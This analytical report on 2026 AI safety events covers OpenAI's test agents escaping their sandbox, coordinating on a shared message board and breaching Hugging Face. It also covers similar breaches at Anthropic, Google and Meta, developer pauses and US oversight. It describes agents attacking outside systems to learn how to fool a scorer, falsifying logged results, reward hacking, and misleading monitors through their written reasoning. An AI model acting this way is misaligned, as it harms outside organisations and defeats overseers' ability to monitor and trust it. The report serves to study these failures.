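On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and began to monitor all uses of the model that involved tools. It also imposed its strictest isolation on Astra's training and tests, and kept many of them on hold until they met the new standard. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. By then, much of the protection inside the company was in place. AFP reported that the release began on 3 September, and the version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests.

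The precaution looks justified, since in AISI's later tests Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed run. But the designation involved judgement. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, and Irregular found that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened one. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited that result.

These cases show that developers sometimes act on incomplete evidence, as frameworks are meant to make them do. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks caused the action, because OpenAI and Anthropic also had their reputations, customers and governments to consider, and there is no comparable company without a framework. Most of the precautionary steps also involved fairly little commercial sacrifice, because a model rated High can still be sold with safeguards. The Critical level was the harder test, because OpenAI was supposed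 to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI also decided when it had done so.

As models reach the top scores on existing tests, a developer's finding that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability also becomes less informative, because it no longer distinguishes models that need stricter safeguards from those that need only the usual ones. Until harder tests exist, a developer that acts on this finding has to apply the stricter safeguards to every new model by default.

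## Case report: the warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The tests fell largely outside OpenAI's safety framework. But more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the company's incident responders had since investigated the agents twice.

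OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, is the fullest account of who noticed what. The security company CrowdStrike helped check key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack that uses it. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block such work and relied on isolation for safety. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computer environment without open internet access. But the agents shared one service, from which they fetched software, and some began leaving messages for one another there. OpenAI calls this their message board.

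An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, led the attack. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents running on the two models executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
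| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and exchange messages. | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network. | A monitoring tool, then incident responders, who trace the scan to an ExploitGym run and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4 to 6 July | The shared service crashes under the agents' activity. | Monitoring systems, then responders, who find that agents have taken administrator control of the service | They take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials, and install a rebuilt version with patches. |
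| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | OpenAI staff | The next day they ask, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 to 21 July | Agents break into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. | A monitoring tool, then responders | They stop the tests on 19 July and find the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI admits it publicly on 21 July. |

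*What OpenAI's staff noticed and decided, according to the company's technical report.*

### The missed chances

The earliest sign involving Hugging Face is missing from the table because nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. On 13 May, an agent searching for a missing biology file used a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. OpenAI disclosed this in August. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found that agents had hijacked two accounts and sent the site oddly formatted files. He and other researchers thought the agents were probing Hugging Face's network for a way in, but found no evidence of a breach.

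Detection failed in this case. Anyone who had read the record in May could have concluded that an agent might use a stranger's account if it could not otherwise finish its task. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the hacking a "clear warning sign", but she said this after the July attack. OpenAI later searched millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour, which gives an idea of how much there was to read.

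Around 26 May, an internal team detected an agent using the message board and other cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said what the team made of this or whom it told, so the team may have misjudged the warning or failed to pass it on. The team could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from what it saw, but it could have concluded that the isolation had failed, and isolation is almost the only safeguard in a hacking test without filters. A reasonable response would have been to close the route to the internet and look for the same behaviour in other runs.

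Waiting also let the models learn from the failure. OpenAI found that models in training sometimes earned rewards after getting around obstacles in ways their trainers had not intended, which makes such behaviour more likely. The internal model that led the attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Closing both in May might therefore have changed the model as well as its environment.

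On 27 June, the responders interpreted much of the evidence correctly. They connected the network scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The response failed at the decision stage, when on-call staff advised against stopping the run, and at escalation, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn how significant the message board was.

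OpenAI has not explained the advice. The activity could have seemed innocent because a hacking test naturally produces hacking, but each agent had an assigned target, and OpenAI's research network was not part of it. A closer look at the shared service would probably have ruled out an innocent explanation, because agents had created two administrator accounts there the previous evening. Responders found the compromise only on 5 July, after the crash.

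A pause would also have been cheap. Suppose a day's pause had cost $100,000 in lost work and would have averted a $20 million loss if the agents were about to attack another company. Under the rule pL > C, pausing was worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures the staff needed only a modest suspicion to justify a pause.

After the crash on 4 July, the responders correctly diagnosed a flaw in the software and had a rebuilt service running early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day. But the responders had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. Anyone who considered the compromise together with the May and June observations could have concluded that the same models, given the same tasks, would search for another way out. It would have been safer to keep the service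 away from the agents or to have someone watch them closely after the restart.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the attack, OpenAI removed the shared service from the environment.

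No alert reached the people running the tests during the attack. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents stated their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, so catching it in hindsight is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different attack or how many false alarms they would raise.

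When Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, OpenAI's staff saw the news and considered whether their company was a victim. OpenAI had detected earlier warning signs but failed to interpret them correctly. Its agents had reached the internet in May, and on 5 July responders had found an internal service under agents' control. Someone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check OpenAI's own logs on the day of the announcement.

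OpenAI made the connection four days later, after agents attacked its own cloud systems. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If OpenAI's later 30-minute limit had applied to this alert, it would have expired about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

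The two warnings that led to firm action, the crash on 4 July and the cloud intrusion on 19 July, both came from harm to OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's cloud, Hugging Face might have traced the attack first, since its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

### Why the tests continued

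OpenAI's account mainly supports the explanation that warnings were missed because knowledge was fragmented within the company. OpenAI wrote that in early July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to leaders responsible for incidents. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet. One internal team knew, but it is unclear how far the knowledge spread.

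OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause a test. The need for these rules also suggests that staff did not already know whom to tell and who could stop a run.

Fragmented knowledge does not explain why the run continued on 27 June, when the responders had information about the scan, the message board and the agents' movement through the network. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI's leaders, because it attributes the failure to gaps in communication between teams rather than to anyone's decision.

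Familiarity with cheating fits the events of 27 June better. OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and tests, and most of the cheating it sees is looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a program. In many tasks, the developer wants the model to find shortcuts. Staff who often saw harmless cheating may have treated the message board as another harmless case, which would be an example of normalisation of deviance.

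The test gave agents many reasons to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A later review by OpenAI also shows how staff could have missed a growing danger if they watched only the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents. During one training run for the model that led the attack, that rate stayed roughly level while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Still, nothing the responders wrote or said in June has become public, so the claim that familiarity misled them is an inference from how common cheating was.

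Time pressure would be a more serious charge, because it could mean that managers understood a warning and overrode it. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported on internal emails it had seen. According to *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, a summary of that report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, two employees had warned senior managers months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests and that extra security protocols were not in place. Executives told staff that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

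The emails predate the incident, so hindsight did not shape them, and they concern the weakness that later let an attack run unnoticed for days. But journalists selected them after the incident, and employees of a large company raise many concerns about problems that never occur. An order to test quickly does not show whether the executives accepted the risk or thought it was small. It also matters whether they ordered other precautions.

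OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, so a launch date can't directly explain why the company kept testing it. Haste could have contributed indirectly, if it left all the models sharing a test environment that nobody had properly secured or monitored.

These explanations can all be true because they apply to different moments. Time pressure may have affected how much monitoring OpenAI had in place before May. Familiarity could explain the advice on 27 June, and fragmented knowledge could explain the quick restart on 7 July. The evidence is strongest for fragmented knowledge, since OpenAI admitted that its leaders had missed the importance of the message board.

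In August, OpenAI promised to continue a review, separate from the technical report, of how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. It conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A spokesperson later told Reuters that the company would share what it learned as the review continued. An account of the on-call staff's reasoning would be the most useful addition.

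### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to run more experiments and look at more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

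The researchers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model. Their instructions were to use only the flaw they were given, and their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the other agents on the board.

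OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had got by cheating. It concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's researchers understood that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

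The investigation also showed that logs can be unreliable evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

The researchers had only six days to read the material, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

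*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it received much fuller data. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its conclusions might have been quite different.

For studying missed warnings, the scope was a bigger limitation than the time. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. All seven concerned the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope, and the researchers did not check the company's technical report. The chronology of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided therefore still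 depends mainly on the company's own account.

Jackson and Ford objected that a company with strong incentives of its own had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so they learned little about the alert of 27 June or the crash of 4 July.

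OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The researchers admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

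To its credit, OpenAI gave outsiders generous access while its own investigation was still under way. It shared the agents' raw reasoning and supplied more data when the outsiders pointed out gaps. METR called this an excellent precedent, but OpenAI set the limits on what the outsiders could access.

Whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern was outside those limits, but the question soon became important. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

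### What a single case can establish

OpenAI's staff saw agents escape in May 2026 and traced more of their activity in June, but the tests continued. This well-documented case disproves a claim that a developer might have made before July 2026, that its staff would stop a test once they saw agents escaping. The case also shows that an organisation can fix the flaw behind an incident and remain exposed to the behaviour that found the flaw.

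This case cannot show how often such warnings lead to harm. OpenAI's monitoring tools may have raised only a handful of similar alerts in the first half of 2026, or hundreds that were nearly all harmless. If there were hundreds, the advice of 27 June looks more like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI could help by publishing how many alerts its responders investigated, how many runs they paused, and how many agents had broken the rules.

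Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. Agents found a new route within about a day of the restart in July, so a short pause followed by a patch might only have delayed them. Suspending the tests until someone was reading the agents' reasoning would have had a better chance of working.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) that the popular story of machines going rogue is wrong and distracts from the real problem. The chronology supports at least part of her objection. The agents' behaviour was new, but OpenAI's staff decided how to isolate and monitor them and whether to let the tests continue.

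State attorneys general may obtain better evidence about those choices. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. Any notes the on-call staff made on 27 June could show whether they considered stopping the run, what they thought the agents were doing, and whether anyone had told them about the escape in May.

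## Other cases at AI companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, and within a day it found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, starting in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August and Google disclosed three on 18 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

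### Breaches found months late

| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told the public | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January 2026 | August | September | Staff were collecting records for METR |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* | Unclear |
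| Meta, one company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |

*Break-ins by AI models during hacking tests.*

In Anthropic's tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

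Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins, so there was no warning to escalate, whereas OpenAI staff had seen agents escape and let the tests continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact. The company had also depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the models' usual safeguards and relied on isolation that failed.

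Anthropic had some earlier signs of the behaviour. Its published reports on previous models had described milder cases of reckless action and motivated reasoning. Monitoring software had also flagged flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the breaches but has not found a single root cause.

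Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation of the breaches. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, and that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clues that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. The July explanation was more favorable to the company, although Anthropic attributes the error to wanting to disclose quickly. Its own staff found the mistake and published it within weeks.

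The July search missed the fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, going well beyond its hacking tests, and reported no other cases as severe. One of its newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it reads a model's written reasoning and judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

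Much less is public about Google's breaches. Its model guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's staff may have known in May and the company kept quiet for about four months, or its monitoring may have missed the breaches for that long, until the newspaper called. OpenAI was also slow, taking 84 days to tell an Australian agency that its Medicare statistics portal had been breached, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

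Meta blamed its breach on a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular, the contractor whose environments also account for all four of Anthropic's breaches. Because the five cases share a contractor, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than five unrelated failures would be. They still show that two developers had failed to check whether a contractor's test was cut off from the internet.

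### Why the counts are not rates

METR had published a broader collection of incidents in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, faking results or hiding what they had done. All four companies therefore had reason to expect escapes before July, though not necessarily an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face.

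The 44 incidents don't establish how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many runs they came from. The rate would be about one in 230 if there were 10,000 runs, or about one in 230,000 if there were ten million. The companies could also report only the incidents they had detected, so a developer with better monitoring would have had more to report.

In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed only six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" in the preceding weeks and had promised to report more. The public record depends heavily on which cases a company decides to publish.

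A low rate of misbehaviour can still produce tens of thousands of incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which Anthropic had designed so that the model could finish the task only by escaping. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Axios's total also includes both failed and successful attempts, and its sources knew of no real harm from most of the incidents.

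Anthropic's July search is more informative because the company published both the number of runs with break-ins and the total number searched. It found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only one kind of incident in one company's hacking tests, and the search was incomplete, as the fourth breach showed.

### Warnings that led to action

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed work several times in 2026.

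| Month | Developer | What prompted it | What the developer held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Signs of reward hacking during training | Claude Mythos Preview's training | Staff undid three days of it |
| April | Anthropic | More flawed training environments than staff could check | Changes to those environments | About a month |
| July | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own breaches | Hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for most of the work |
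| August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | Reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI | An agent that got past network filters | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor out by 19 November |
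| November | Anthropic | No specific incident, according to the company | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

*Work that the two developers stopped, reversed or delayed in 2026.*

Anthropic's July halt and OpenAI's August pause came after models had already broken into other organisations, but the pauses were still useful. Anthropic told reporters that it used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It resumed outside hacking tests by the end of August, but kept some training environments on hold until staff could review them by hand. OpenAI gave safety research priority when it moved its paused work to more secure systems.

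OpenAI reacted faster in September. On the 20th, a research model in training got around the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Fortune (2026) describes a 30-minute limit that is meant to trigger an automatic pause. Detection and escalation had worked this time, but the automatic pause failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. OpenAI then suspended other work on its most capable models, although the known harm from the escape was slight. That week it was also disclosing leaked user images and contacts with government websites, so public pressure may have influenced the decision.

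OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of action before release. The company cancelled a planned October launch after its researchers raised concerns that the model acted without authorisation. The delay to the product line was short, as Zvi, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models on 19 November, at most seven weeks after the planned launch. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it stays within the limits its users set.

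Anthropic acted in February and April, before any of its breaches was known. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders, and went back to an earlier version. In April, they froze changes to the training environments and flagged for repair more than 10% of those in use. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. None of these measures covered the outside hacking tests where models were escaping.

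Outsiders learned about the February reversal from the 31 August post, when Anthropic had a reason to show that it had been careful. If no model had broken into anything, the company might never have mentioned the reversal. Developers may have handled many other warnings well without telling anyone, so the public cases can't show what share of warnings leads to action.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

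Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. The company will postpone training again if it is not satisfied with its safeguards in January. It is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve the next generation, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

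The delay is small compared with the speed of the work. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic did not stop completely, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, notes that it had kept releasing new models in recent months.

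The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. This is at most weak evidence that developers overestimate how much waiting would hurt them, because it is only one day's price change and traders were also reacting to Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

No known harm forced this delay, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise that point. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by stating what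 test result would make it stop.

### Warnings from staff

Employees had been asking for a slower pace since the summer. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for greater coordination over the speed of AI development. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed it, and said the company supported "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would need governments and other developers to take part. In September, Amodei (2026) publicly called for slower progress himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

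The letter concerned the whole industry, so no single decision shows whether anyone acted on it. A developer could also agree with it and give up little as long as its rivals had not agreed to slow down. The November delay went further because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported a more specific warning in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. In some tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some of the sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

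OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining to improve security. If this was the delay that Amodei announced six days later, the decision came before the article.

None of the sources gave their names. Employees have good reasons to stay anonymous when they criticise their employer, and two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one. But readers can't tell how many of them had worked with the models or how many of their colleagues disagreed. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI staff were divided in September, when some reportedly saw the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and others doubted that the company could prevent all such behaviour.

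Published evidence supports part of the account. In its experiments, Anthropic showed that Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead a monitor and found weak signs that what the model wrote differed from its internal state. The claim that newer models are sometimes impossible to control still depends mainly on the unnamed sources.

Some employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article included no direct response to this from executives. OpenAI's record is mixed. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, but its executives had earlier pressed for faster testing, according to the emails The New York Times saw.

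Some insiders suggest keeping the most capable models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-ins during tests at all four developers support that answer.

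## The record of governments

Governments know little about unreleased AI models unless developers report what they find, give official testers access, or have an accident they cannot hide. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

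President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of him, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that he had campaigned against it as a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation". His stated objection was the burden on companies, so he was making a trade-off rather than disputing a particular warning. The reports would have provided only weak warning anyway, because they contained only what developers had found themselves and gave officials no power to stop a release. Still, without them, officials were more likely to miss the next warning unless a company chose to pass it on.

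### Washington's response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to announce that Claude Mythos Preview had made a large advance in hacking. The warning came from the company's own tests, before any public disaster, and the White House took it seriously. By early May, officials were considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Officials were also looking for a way to let agencies use Anthropic's new models, even though the Defense Department was trying to designate the company a supply chain risk.

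*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading companies made testing agreements that month, under which a group from several agencies looks for demonstrable risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose what it would do if a model failed.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the change to concern about American competitiveness.

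The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to a comparison in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The reported objections concerned the burden of the review on companies, not whether Mythos was dangerous. Officials had detected the warning and believed it, but they accepted less time for testing to reduce that burden.

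### What "approval" means in practice

Hashim, Irwin and Ford's claim that the administration already approves releases is hard to square with the text of the June order, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. The order sets up a voluntary process with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
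- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

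Although the testing group that companies agreed to work with in May looks at biological weapons, the order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that greatly helped people make biological weapons but was ordinary at hacking would therefore fall outside the process. The test is also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found nothing or found something and let the release go ahead.

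The government has acted more forcefully than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress, this forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview the next day, saying it was acting at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

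In this case, OpenAI waited for the government's permission although no published rule required it. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other companies. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government as a large customer. The documents support calling the practice an informal approval system backed by export controls, but they don't establish that every later model has needed approval.

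The administration could settle the question by publishing the testing framework it completed in August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had described the framework to a select group of companies but had no plans to release it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to keep doing much the same evaluations as before. Companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the secrecy and said that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). If the framework stays secret, officials could favour one company over another, and nobody outside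 would know whether a delay reflected a real warning.

Approval before release also does not prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. On the day Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared, the agents that would attack Hugging Face three days later were already back on the internet. Most of them ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which a review before launch would not have covered.

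### Trump's objection to guardrails

In September, after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press reported that he has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and national security priority. His June order attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

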